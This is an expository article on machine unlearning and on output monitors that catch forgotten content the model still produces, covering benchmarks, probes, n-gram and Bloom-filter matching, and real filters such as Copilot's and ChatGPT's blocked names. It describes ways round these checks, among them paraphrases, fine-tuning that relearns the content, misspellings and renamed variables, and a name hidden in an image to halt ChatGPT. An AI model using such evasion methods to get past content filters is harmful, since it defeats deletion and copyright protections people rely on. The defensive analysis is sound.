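# Monitoring generated text for recovered content that machine unlearning was meant to remove

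## Machine unlearning and how forgotten content returns

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or its behaviour, so that it acts as if chosen data had not been in its training set. The data or facts to remove make up the forget set, and the data whose effect on the model must survive make up the retain set. Unlearning is often incomplete, and forget-set information reappears in the model's output, sometimes copied and sometimes reworded. This information is called recovered content. An output monitor is a component that checks generated text for recovered content, and a monitor that also blocks such text is an output filter. The monitor needs a reference record, which is a stored account of what the model should have forgotten and may hold names, passages or the weights of a classifier.

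People ask for unlearning on different grounds. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, interpret the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as obliging model providers to honour users' deletion requests. These requests keep arriving, so a provider may have to alter a model repeatedly. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who make requests 31 days apart, each entitled to a result within 30 days, which requires two separate changes. Copyright holders have also gone to court, including several newspapers that sued OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). The same paper reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 and that a court challenge overturned the decision, so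 the law's requirements for trained models seem far from settled. When the target is hazardous knowledge, usually no outside party has requested its removal. The developer wants a model that cannot help with, say, weapons, but often cannot identify which documents the model learned it from.

### Retraining and its approximations

The straightforward method is to delete the forget set and retrain from scratch. The resulting model, called the retain model, is the standard of comparison for other unlearning methods. Unlearning is exact if U(A(D), D_f) and A(D without D_f) have the same probability distribution over the random choices made in training, where D is the training set, D_f is the forget set, A is the training procedure and U is the unlearning procedure. Xu and colleagues point out that agreement between the two models on a finite list of prompts does not establish that unlearning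 is exact.

Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so developers approximate it by briefly fine-tuning the existing model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable. Many variants add ordinary training on the retain set to limit damage to the model's other abilities. These objectives directly control only the probability of particular answers, so a model that refuses to answer may still contain the information.

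### Three benchmarks and a running example

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write twenty questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs, and the unlearning method then had to remove what the model had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model cannot have learned about them elsewhere, and training a retain model takes little compute. Two of the measures they used are common in this field. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, in the same order but with gaps allowed. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how probable the unlearned model and the retain model each make true answers relative to false ones; a high value means the test finds no difference. None of the four methods they tested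 reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the smallest forget set, and on the larger sets the models that scored well had become unusable.

One of the invented authors is Hsiao Yun-Hwa, born in Taipei in 1991, who writes about leadership and whose father is a civil engineer. Suppose the model must forget her, including her father's profession. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) presents the question about his profession as multiple choice, with doctor, teacher and architect as the wrong options. A model that knows nothing about her would still pick the right answer about a quarter of the time. A monitor that reads only the sentence "her father is a civil engineer" cannot tell whether the model remembered the fact or guessed it.

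MUSE uses real text. Its news corpus consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, divided at random, and its book corpus uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan wiki as the retain set. MUSE tests word-for-word recall by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original, and tests knowledge by asking questions. It scores both with ROUGE. The book corpus is awkward because the wiki pages repeat facts from the novels, and the model is supposed to retain the pages while forgetting the novels.

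The third benchmark, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), tests hazardous knowledge. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are a proxy, since a model that can answer them may still be unable to help anyone do harm.

### Indirect questions and later training

An indirect query describes the forgotten subject without naming it. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) lists five indirect queries about Hsiao, including one that asks for a Taiwanese author known for work on leadership. The tested model's answers to all five contain her name. Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, report more generally that a model may reject the original question and still give the same fact in reply to a paraphrase or a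 set of clues. This would be expected if fine-tuning had lowered the probability of an answer mainly for questions similar to those it used. Rewording does not always recover the content, however. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried it against eight unlearning methods on WMDP questions. Seven resisted it, though four of those had also reduced the model's general ability.

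Further training can bring back unlearned content even when the new text does not contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless material that was related to the forget set but that they had checked for answers to the test questions and found none. For WMDP, they used paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles. They then asked the models 70 questions without the answer options and had a language model grade the replies from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after the harmless fine-tuning, close to the grade before any unlearning. For TOFU, they trained on material about each author that left out one of that author's books. The model named the missing book more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

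A small artificial experiment in the same paper gives the likely reason. Hu and colleagues taught a model lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and retrained the model on extracts that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced "Mark" again in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in each list, and in none if it had occurred once. Retraining on gibberish brought the pair back in only 9% of cases. Unlearning had apparently left the link between the two names in place, so retraining on the first brought back the second. This suggests that new training text about Hsiao's books might bring back her father's profession, provided the original data linked the two often enough.

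Whether a monitor helps here depends on who runs the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them and run the result without a monitor. When a customer fine-tunes through a company's service, the output still passes through that company, which can monitor it. Hu and colleagues describe prompt filters and guardrails (external checks on a model's inputs or outputs) as a simple defence, but did not test these against someone who also disguises the request.

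### Would perfect unlearning be enough?

Both of these routes exploit imperfect unlearning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a third route would remain even if unlearning were exact. Language models can learn from their prompt (in-context learning), so a user can reintroduce the removed content there.

Shumailov and colleagues use tigers as an example. Suppose a developer removes the concept perfectly, leaving a model identical to one never trained on tigers. The model still has the concept of a cat, as well as the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs to describe zebras. If a user defines a new word as a big striped cat and asks about it, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove size and stripes, and the model could then no longer describe zebras. A better unlearning method would not help,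 because a model never trained on the data is already the best result unlearning can achieve. The researchers conclude that developers must filter both the model's inputs and its outputs.

The argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often a model can rebuild forbidden knowledge from a hint. It depends largely on the premise that the remaining knowledge is enough to rebuild the rest. That is plausible for a chemistry recipe, where a user supplies a definition and gets back something new. The premise fails for the profession of Hsiao's father, which can't be inferred from knowledge of Taipei, leadership or engineering. Someone has to state it in the prompt, and a user who does so learns nothing when the model repeats it.

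The case is different when the system itself retrieves the missing text. A user asks about Hsiao, a search step finds an old biography, and the model passes on a fact that the user did not have. Xu and colleagues warn of this, listing document stores, caches and the memory of AI agents among the places from which a removed target can return after the model has changed. But a retain model with the same biography in its prompt would give the same answer, so the unlearning has not failed by the usual privacy standard. Shumailov and colleagues set aside the use of unlearning for privacy and discuss only content that a developer wants to forbid. A promise to unlearn a personal fact therefore requires a filter only if it covered what the whole system discloses, and not just what the model learned in training.

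The argument also does not show that filtering works. The paper predicts that filters will be limited too, because whether a text is permissible can depend on its context. The argument supports a weaker but still important claim that unlearning alone cannot guarantee what a capable model will write.

### Traces in the hidden states

A fourth source of recovered content is the model's hidden states. As the model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, and a final step turns the last one into a score for every possible next word. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically that information can sit in the hidden state without affecting the output. If moving the hidden state in some direction adds the same amount to every word's score, the model's word probabilities do not change. More generally, let ε measure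 how far a direction's effect on the scores is from uniform. The information about a secret S that reaches the next word is then at most ε² times the variance of the signal that S leaves along that direction. The information about S in the hidden state has a lower bound that does not depend on ε. An unlearning method could therefore suppress S completely in the output without erasing any of the information about it from the hidden state. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

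Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder, or probe, on the hidden states of each layer of an unlearned model. They trained each probe to produce the answers to 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%. They did this for TOFU, MUSE's news corpus and the biology part of WMDP, with models of one to seven billion parameters. For most unlearning methods, the probes recovered more than appeared in the model's own output. For example, the correct answer to one news question was the year 2005. A model unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats forget-set answers as examples to avoid, answered 2004, but the probe on its layer 28 produced 2005.

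They also fine-tuned the unlearned news models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The scores below are ROUGE scores out of 100. Before unlearning, the model scored 56.3 on word-for-word recall and 63.7 on questions.

| Unlearning method | Recall, unlearned | Recall, retrained | Questions, unlearned | Questions, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
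| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM (NPO hardened against retraining) | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS (trained against the probes) | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

NPO's jump from 0.3 to 41.5 is weaker evidence than Hu and colleagues' result, because here the retraining text came from the forget set itself. Two methods ended up well above the original model's 56.3, so the retraining must have taught some of the text afresh. The probes may also have learned some of the content in training, because they trained on forget-set questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no run on a retain model to show how much a probe could pick up from those questions alone. That baseline need not be near zero. In Maini and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 on TOFU's answers before it had seen any of the authors. PARS, the remedy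 that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, does best after retraining, but its advantage over SAM in word-for-word recall works out to 35% from the figures in the table, not the 61% they report.

For an output monitor, the question-answering scores may matter more than the hidden-layer results. NPO nearly eliminated word-for-word recall, but the model still scored 41.3 on questions without any retraining or probing. Some of that score may come from guessing, but much of what a monitor would have to catch on such a model is probably not copied text.

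### Substitute or second layer

A developer can use an output monitor as a substitute for unlearning, leaving the model unchanged and relying on the monitor alone to keep the unwanted content out of its output. Or the developer can apply unlearning first and add the monitor as a second layer to catch any content that returns.

Most experiments test filtering as a substitute for unlearning rather than as a check on an unlearned model. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker and colleagues (2024) filtered the output of a LLaMA-2 model that they had fine-tuned on TOFU and never unlearned. *GUARD* (2025), which presents a method for steering a model away from forgotten content as it writes, also lists output filtering among the training-free alternatives. The comparison filters in *ICCU* (2026) also run on an unmodified model, but they check the question instead of the answer.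 Tiwary and colleagues combine the two uses in a system where the original model drafts an answer and an unlearned model helps check it. The system compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the draft's words. If the draft is much more likely under the original model, the system rejects it and draws another. The unlearned model serves as the reference, while the model that writes the answers still contains the data.

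The choice affects what the developer can promise. A substitute for unlearning, such as a filter, leaves the information in the weights, so anyone who obtains the weights can get the information without going through the filter. Maini and colleagues excluded prompt-based unlearning from TOFU for a similar reason, writing that it "does not yield any real privacy" in the sense of the right to be forgotten.

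A filter that does well in published tests as a substitute for unlearning may do noticeably worse as a second layer behind an unlearned model. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on TOFU reproduces the reference answers almost perfectly, with a ROUGE score of 0.98, so the filter has full, fluent disclosures to detect whenever someone asks about an author whose details should be withheld. An unlearned model's disclosures should be rarer and more often partial or oddly worded. The odd or partial wording makes them harder to recognise, and because they are rarer, false positives (harmless responses that the monitor flags) will make up a larger share of its alarms.

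## Filters that hold a list of forgotten names and passages

The simplest reference record is a list of what the model should have forgotten, such as people's names or passages from documents. The filter blocks any response that matches an entry. A provider can add entries without any training, which makes this an attractive way to handle deletion requests. However, the filter checks only for listed names and passages, so it can miss responses that reveal the information someone wanted removed without using them. It can also block a response that contains one but reveals none of that information.

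### Four filters on TOFU

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes an early test of the idea on a model that had learned all of TOFU's invented authors. Thaker and colleagues first instructed the model to behave as if it did not know the forgotten authors, but this had no effect on its answers. They then tried four filters on its output.

Two of the filters were language models, GPT-4 and a LLaMA-2-7B that had not been trained on TOFU. Each received the response and the names of the forgotten authors, and had to output yes or no depending on whether the response contained information about any of them. The third was a small classifier that the researchers attached to LLaMA-2-7B and trained on TOFU, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The last was a keyword search for the names.

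In the table, "forget" is the percentage of questions about forgotten authors that the system declined to answer, and "retain" is the percentage of questions about the other authors that it answered correctly. The forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors make up 1%, 5% and 10% of the data.

| Filter | Forget, 2 authors | Retain | Forget, 10 authors | Retain | Forget, 20 authors | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
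| GPT-4 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 92.2 | 99.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, untrained | 82.5 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 9.9 | 92.5 | 21.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B with classifier | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 93 |
| Keyword search | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 92 | 100 |

Keyword search never blocked an answer about a retained author, and it made no mistakes on the smallest forget set. It did this well largely because nearly every question in the TOFU benchmark names exactly one author, and the answers usually repeat the name. Thaker and colleagues expect keyword search to do poorly in general and take its success here as a sign that benchmarks need facts that are harder to separate.

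Even on TOFU, 32 of the 400 answers about the 20 forgotten authors (8%) got past the filter. Presumably most of them left out the author's name. If someone asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does and the model replies "Her father is a civil engineer", the response contains nothing on the list but still reveals his occupation.

The untrained LLaMA-2-7B made the opposite error. With ten names on the list, it blocked about 90% of the answers about retained authors, nearly as often as it blocked answers about forgotten ones. To answer correctly, the model has to identify the person the response is about and compare that person with every name in the prompt. It seems to have defaulted to answering "yes" when the list got longer. Thaker and colleagues did not establish the cause, and they suggest that the particular names may matter as well as the number. The model did slightly better with 20 names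 than with ten, which is consistent with that suggestion.

The classifier's results suggest that the yes-or-no prompt was a bigger weakness than the model. The classifier used the same LLaMA-2-7B weights, and with 20 forgotten authors the system still answered 93% of the retained questions correctly. But it needs labelled examples of both forgotten and retained text, and the researchers trained a new one for each forget set. GPT-4 needed no examples, though it may have had an unfair advantage because it generated TOFU's fictional authors. Using GPT-4 also means sending the text to an outside company, which a hospital that wants to keep patient records out of a model's answers may not be allowed to do.

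All of these figures are for undisguised requests, since Thaker and colleagues tested only ordinary questions about the forgotten authors.

### When the answer is a single letter

The same approach fails on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, because the model's whole response may be "B". A "B" that identifies a step in making a pathogen is the same text as a "B" in a school geography quiz, so an output filter cannot distinguish them.

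Thaker and colleagues therefore applied the filter to the question instead. They used LLaMA-2-7B to check whether the question touched on subjects such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If a question on one of these subjects was unsuitable, the system prompted the main model to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 56.6%. A monitor could also read the question and answer together, which would show it which option "B" refers to, but they did not try this.

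### Storing topics instead of names

*ICCU*, published in 2026 by Pan and Wang, extends the question-screening approach. An output monitor could store the forget set the way *ICCU* does, though *ICCU* itself does not monitor output.

The method turns the forget set into a list of topics. An embedding model converts each forget-set question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring embeddings, and the system stores the average of each group, called its centroid. A language model then reads some questions from each group and writes a short rule describing them. One rule for WMDP covers requests for "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents". The provider can then delete the original questions.

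When a query arrives, the system computes its distance from the nearest centroid as d = 1 − e·c, where e is the query's embedding, c is the centroid and both have length one. If d is above a threshold, the query goes straight to the main model. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the query matches any of the rules for the three nearest centroids. To set the threshold, Pan and Wang find the distance that 95% of each deletion request's own questions fall within, then use the largest such distance over all requests. At most about one in twenty of a request's original questions should therefore skip the rule check.

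Each check prevents some of the other's mistaken refusals. With Llama-3-8B, the distance check alone refused 5.0% of the harmless MMLU questions and the rule check alone refused 27.4%, but the two together refused 3.1%. The distance check also saves time, because most harmless queries never reach the language model. The average MMLU question took 45 milliseconds with both checks and 139 with the rule check alone.

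Pan and Wang compared ICCU with two of the filters from Thaker and colleagues, which they adapted to take questions as input. The figures below are refusal rates (%) for the 20-author forget set, again with Llama-3-8B.

| Filter | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Forgotten, in French | Forgotten, in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of names | 50.7 | 14.8 | not tested | not tested |
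| Trained classifier | 100 | 0.0 | 49.2 | 11.3 |
| ICCU | 92.5 | 0.6 | 93.8 | 94.5 |

The classifier's perfect English scores probably reflect overfitting, as Pan and Wang suggest, and they did not carry over to other languages. Pan and Wang's results for the smaller forget sets make every filter look worse than it was, because they tested the filters after the system had received all three deletion requests. By then, 18 of the 198 authors who counted as retained for the smallest set (about 9%) were on the list, so most of ICCU's refusals there (7.5%) may have been correct.

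The comparison leaves out keyword search. In Thaker and colleagues' test, keyword search blocked 92% of the answers about 20 forgotten authors and none of the other answers, which is roughly what ICCU achieves on questions. ICCU may therefore add little to keyword search in English for people with distinctive names. It matters more when the forgotten material has no name to search for. On WMDP, ICCU refused 93% to 97% of the hazardous questions, whereas the prompted filter refused 33% to 76%, depending on the subject and the model.

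ICCU also works better with a long list. Pan and Wang gave it 20 unlearning requests covering five authors each, which produced 400 rules. As the list grew, the refusal rate for earlier requests changed by at most two percentage points, and the rate for retained authors stayed between 2% and 5%. This is probably because the language model is given only three rules at a time, while the untrained LLaMA-2-7B in the 2024 experiment had to compare each response with every name at once.

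Screening the query misses forgotten content that appears in the answer to an unrelated question, and only an output monitor can catch it. For example, someone may ask for a reading list on leadership, which is far from any stored topic, and the model's answer may include Hsiao's name and family history. An output monitor could embed the answer and compare it with the same centroids, though closeness in meaning is a rough guide to whether two texts state the same fact.

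### Matching passages word for word

For documents, the list has to store the wording itself. A developer records every sequence of, say, ten consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage. A passage of 100 tokens yields 91 overlapping sequences. The filter divides each response into sequences the same way, so it finds a match if the response copies any ten consecutive tokens from the passage.

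In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built this check into text generation and called the method memorisation-free decoding. Before the model adds a token, the system checks the ten-token sequence that the token would complete. If that sequence is on the list, the system sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. It checks only the newest sequence because the earlier ones have already passed.

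A filter can instead check the whole response after the model finishes and request a new one if it matches. This can fail when the model is very likely to produce the memorised text, because every attempt may repeat it. A check that looks only for complete copies also misses a response that starts by copying and then diverges from the original.

A long window lets short copies through, while a short one blocks ordinary phrases. Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that even a ten-token window catches some common expressions. A ten-token filter also cannot recognise "Her father is a civil engineer" on its own, because the sentence is shorter than ten tokens. A six-token window would catch it, but would also block the same sentence about anyone else whose father was a civil engineer. Exact matching therefore suits a novel or a news article much better than a personal fact.

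### False matches in a Bloom filter

A large text collection contains billions of sequences, and the system must search them before it outputs each token. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records whether an item belongs to a set without storing the item.

A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, all initially 0. It uses k hash functions, each of which turns a piece of text into a position in the row. The positions look random, but the same text always gives the same ones. To add a sequence, the system computes its k positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up a sequence, it computes the positions again and reports a match if every bit there is 1. The filter never misses an exact copy of a stored sequence, but it may match a new sequence by accident if other entries have set all of its bits.

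The chance of an accident follows from how full the row is. After n sequences have gone in, the system has set a bit kn times, and the chance that a particular bit is still 0 is about e^(-kn/m). The chance that it is 1 is therefore 1-e^(-kn/m). A false match requires this at all k positions, so its probability is about

(1-e^(-kn/m))^k.

With 10 bits for each stored sequence and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and the formula gives a false-match rate of about 0.0082 per lookup. A response of 500 tokens involves roughly 500 lookups, so the chance that none of them produces a false match is 0.9918 to the power of 500, or under 2%. A filter with these settings that blocked the whole response on any match would block almost every long answer.

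With 30 bits for each sequence and 21 hash functions, kn/m is still 0.7, but the probability falls to the cube of its earlier value, about 0.00000055. About one 500-token response in 3,600 would then contain a false match. The extra memory is practical for most forget sets, since a million tokens of text produce about a million sequences, which take up less than four megabytes at 30 bits each.

A developer could get a similar error rate from the smaller filter by requiring three matches in a row, since three independent false matches in it are as unlikely as one in the larger filter. The smaller filter would then miss any copy shorter than 12 tokens.

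How much a false match matters also depends on what the system does next. In memorisation-free decoding, the model only has to choose a different token, and Ippolito and colleagues found no effect on its performance in other tasks. If the filter withholds the response, the user loses the whole answer. Because the hash functions do not change, a phrase that matches by accident will match every time it appears in any user's answer, until the developer rebuilds the filter.

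Storing every ten-token sequence in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, took 40.5 gigabytes. Leaving out sequences that occurred only once reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes. Leaving them out makes sense for a whole training set, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text, but it would be a mistake for a forget set, because a person who asks for deletion may appear in only one document.

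### Copies with small changes

A Bloom filter is guaranteed to catch exact copies of the sequences on its list, but it can miss near copies. If the filter checks ten-token sequences, changing one token alters all ten sequences that contain it. A response that differs from the original at every tenth token can therefore pass the filter with 90% of the text intact.

Ippolito and colleagues found that models produce such near-copies without being asked to. They applied memorisation-free decoding to GPT-Neo models of up to six billion parameters, giving each model the first 50 tokens of a passage from the Pile and letting it write the next 50. The filter made the continuations less similar to the originals, especially for passages that occurred many times in the training data. But when it ruled out the exact next token, the models often wrote a close substitute, such as a different spelling,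 a change of punctuation or "&" for "and", and then continued with the memorised text. A human reader would consider some of the results copies.

To estimate how much exact matching misses, the researchers also looked at GPT-Neo's unfiltered output. They counted a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.75. In the worst case, this doubled the number of memorised passages compared with exact matching. They chose the cut-off by looking at examples and warn that it may count too many or too few passages.

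*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to write a near-copy of a passage, instead of checking a single response. The method searches the model's probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the probability of a near-copy. This revealed substantially more memorisation than exact matching does, with large differences between kinds of text and sizes of model. The gap between the two methods does not always widen as models grow. For the Pythia models and a collection of Enron emails, exact copies made up a much larger share of the memorisation found in the bigger models.

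A developer can make the filter catch trivial changes by ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation when computing the hashes, but it will still miss synonyms and changes in word order. A filter that tolerates more variation will also block more text that it should allow. Ippolito and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the possible changes in advance, particularly as models get better at rewriting.

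### GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

The best-documented passage filter in everyday use is the one in GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. It is meant to help programmers avoid copying code without credit or against its licence. The model has not unlearned the code, but the technical task is much the same as for a forget set of documents.

In June 2022, GitHub introduced an option to block suggestions of 150 characters or more that match public code, ignoring differences in whitespace (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). It later added an option to show the suggestion with a list of the places where the code appears and their licences (GitHub, 2023). The system compares each suggestion, together with the code around it, against an index of all public code on the site. This comparison must finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds, which shows that checking a list of billions of files need not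 slow the user down noticeably.

GitHub reports that fewer than 1% of suggestions match. Matches are very rare when the programmer is working in an existing application and much more common in an empty file, where the model has little context to adapt to. Many matches also appear in dozens or hundreds of projects, so it is hard to say which one the model copied. GitHub suggests testing the feature by asking for "fizz buzz", a beginner's exercise that many people have solved in the same way. A match on code this common is poor evidence that the model has disclosed anything. A forget-set filter would have the same problem with stock phrases in a deleted document.

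Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot in 2022 with the blocking option on. The option stopped the model from completing a well-known function in its original form. But when they changed the style of the prompt, for example by giving the variables French names, the model reproduced the rest of the function in the new style. Sometimes the output got past the filter without a change in the prompt's style, because it contained small errors or different capitalisation. Some changes in whitespace also got through, although GitHub had said that the filter ignores whitespace. The researchers suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces. They shared the findings with GitHub and OpenAI before submitting the paper, so the filter may have improved since.

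GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so it can lack recent code and can still contain code that its owner has since deleted. That schedule is tolerable for giving credit but would be too slow for a provider that must act on a deletion request within 30 days, as in the MUSE example. Some versions of Copilot also cannot block matches and only report them.

Much less is public about how chatbot companies filter copyrighted prose. OpenAI has an internal effort called Project Giraffe, which publishers suing the company describe as a way to identify and block infringing outputs. Moreno (2026), in *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*, reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in February to answer questions about it. In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) asks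 for legal fees connected with the project and a jury instruction that OpenAI deleted billions of output logs. Such logs would be the natural evidence of how much copied text users received.

### The names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it could not write the name "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, erased what it had written and showed an error message. Users soon found other names with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, so the filter was evidently part of the ChatGPT product, not the model.

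OpenAI did not explain the list. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, a law professor. In both cases the filter suppressed fabrications, which deleting training data would not reliably prevent. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI added at least one other person to the list in response to a deletion request, but also points out that most explanations of the list, including Ars Technica's, are speculation.

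OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed the block within days. The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* describes one man with that name, a theatre professor who died in 2023. He had trouble with travel and banking for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. The filter could not distinguish him from any other David Mayer, so a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

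The block was also easy to evade by accident. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would write "David Meyer" and other spellings. Many users had guessed that the block concerned the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, but ZME Science reports that the chatbot would discuss him as "David de Rothschild". The filter therefore stopped harmless sentences about unrelated people but allowed a full account of the man users thought it protected. Testing on TOFU could not have revealed either problem, because its invented authors do not share names and its questions give those names in full.

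A filter that ends the conversation also gives outsiders a way to interrupt it. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely visible type inside an image of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and the user might not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could add a blocked name to its pages to keep ChatGPT from reading them. Withholding only the sentence that contains the name would do less damage, though users could still work out from the errors which names are on the list.

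### A list for other people to apply

The developer of an open model cannot filter what other people generate with it, but can give them the list. The developer of the Swiss model Apertus promises something similar in its use policy, quoted in the online discussion *Apertus*. The policy describes a downloadable file of hash values, based on the deletion requests the developer has received, that anyone running the model can use to remove personal data from its output. The hashes do not show the names or passages in readable form, although someone who guesses an entry may be able to confirm it.

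The policy strongly advises users to download and apply the filter every six months. If a person's request arrives just after an update, even an operator who follows this advice could take half a year to block the data, and an operator who ignores it will never block the data. Exact hashes also miss reworded text, because a small change in wording produces a different value. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in their own filter.

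## Recognising a forgotten fact in new words

Suppose a model was meant to forget the sentence "Her father is a civil engineer", which is about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The response "Her father designs bridges" still reveals what he does, but matching against a list of names and passages would miss it. "Her father is a chef" reveals nothing, yet it looks more like the forgotten sentence because it shares four of that sentence's six words, while the response about bridges shares only two. The ROUGE-L scores are 0.73 out of 1 for the chef response and 0.40 for the bridges response. To tell them apart, a monitor has to compare what the sentences mean, and its developer first has to decide which responses count as disclosure.

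### What counts as disclosure

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* defines disclosure in its instructions for GPT-4o, which graded the responses in the experiments. A response discloses a forgotten fact if it contains specific information that is absent from the question, that a model could not plausibly guess from it, and that matches or closely paraphrases the forgotten answer.

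If the user asked what Hsiao's father does for a living, "Her father designs bridges" meets these conditions, but "Her father is a chef" does not, because it doesn't match the forgotten answer. A reply that Hsiao speaks Mandarin doesn't count even if the forgotten text mentioned it, because that is easy to guess about someone born in Taipei. If the user has already written that her father is a civil engineer, a reply that repeats this adds nothing. The monitor therefore needs the question as well as the response.

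Yes-or-no questions fit the definition badly. If someone asks "Is her father a civil engineer?" and the model replies "Yes", the user has learned the fact even though all the specific information was in the question. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, use such guesses to attack AI agents that a user has told to forget something. But a model that replies "Yes" may also be guessing. One question in TOFU is whether the author Kalkidan Abera's books are available in other languages, and Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, point out that a model can easily get such questions right without knowing anything about the author.

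### When the model guesses correctly

Correct guesses are common on TOFU. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* includes results for a retain model, a Llama-3.1-8B that was never trained on the 20 forgotten authors. GPT-4o judged that this model disclosed the forgotten answer to 95 of the 400 direct questions (23.75%) and to 3.6% of the indirect questions. The model trained on all the authors scored 98.25% and 15.6%.

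Some of the retain model's successes are surprising. When asked about Hsiao's gender identity, it gave the forgotten answer, that she is a member of the LGBTQ+ community. The researchers think it had picked up patterns that the forgotten authors share with the others. GPT-4o's conflicting instructions may also have inflated the figure. They rule out anything a model could reasonably write from the question alone, but they also require a "yes" if any fact in the response matches the forgotten answer.

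Whether a correct guess is a failure depends on what the developer promised. By the usual standard for unlearning, the retain model's guesses cannot be failures. The person who asked for deletion may still consider a correct guess a failure, since a stranger has now read a true statement about them. But the stranger has less reason to believe the statement if the model often guesses. On the direct questions, the fully trained model gave apparent disclosures only about four times as often as the retain model, so a single apparent disclosure is fairly weak evidence that a model still holds the data. Disclosure of a fact with many possible values, such as a full name, would be much stronger evidence.

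A developer could allow for this in advance by testing a model that never saw the data on the forget-set questions and marking the facts it gets right. The monitor could still block those facts, but the developer would know that an alarm for one of them may not mean unlearning had failed.

### Distance between embeddings

The simplest way to compare meanings is to compare embeddings. The monitor converts the forgotten fact and the response into embeddings f and r and computes their cosine similarity,

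cos(f, r) = (f · r) / (|f| |r|).

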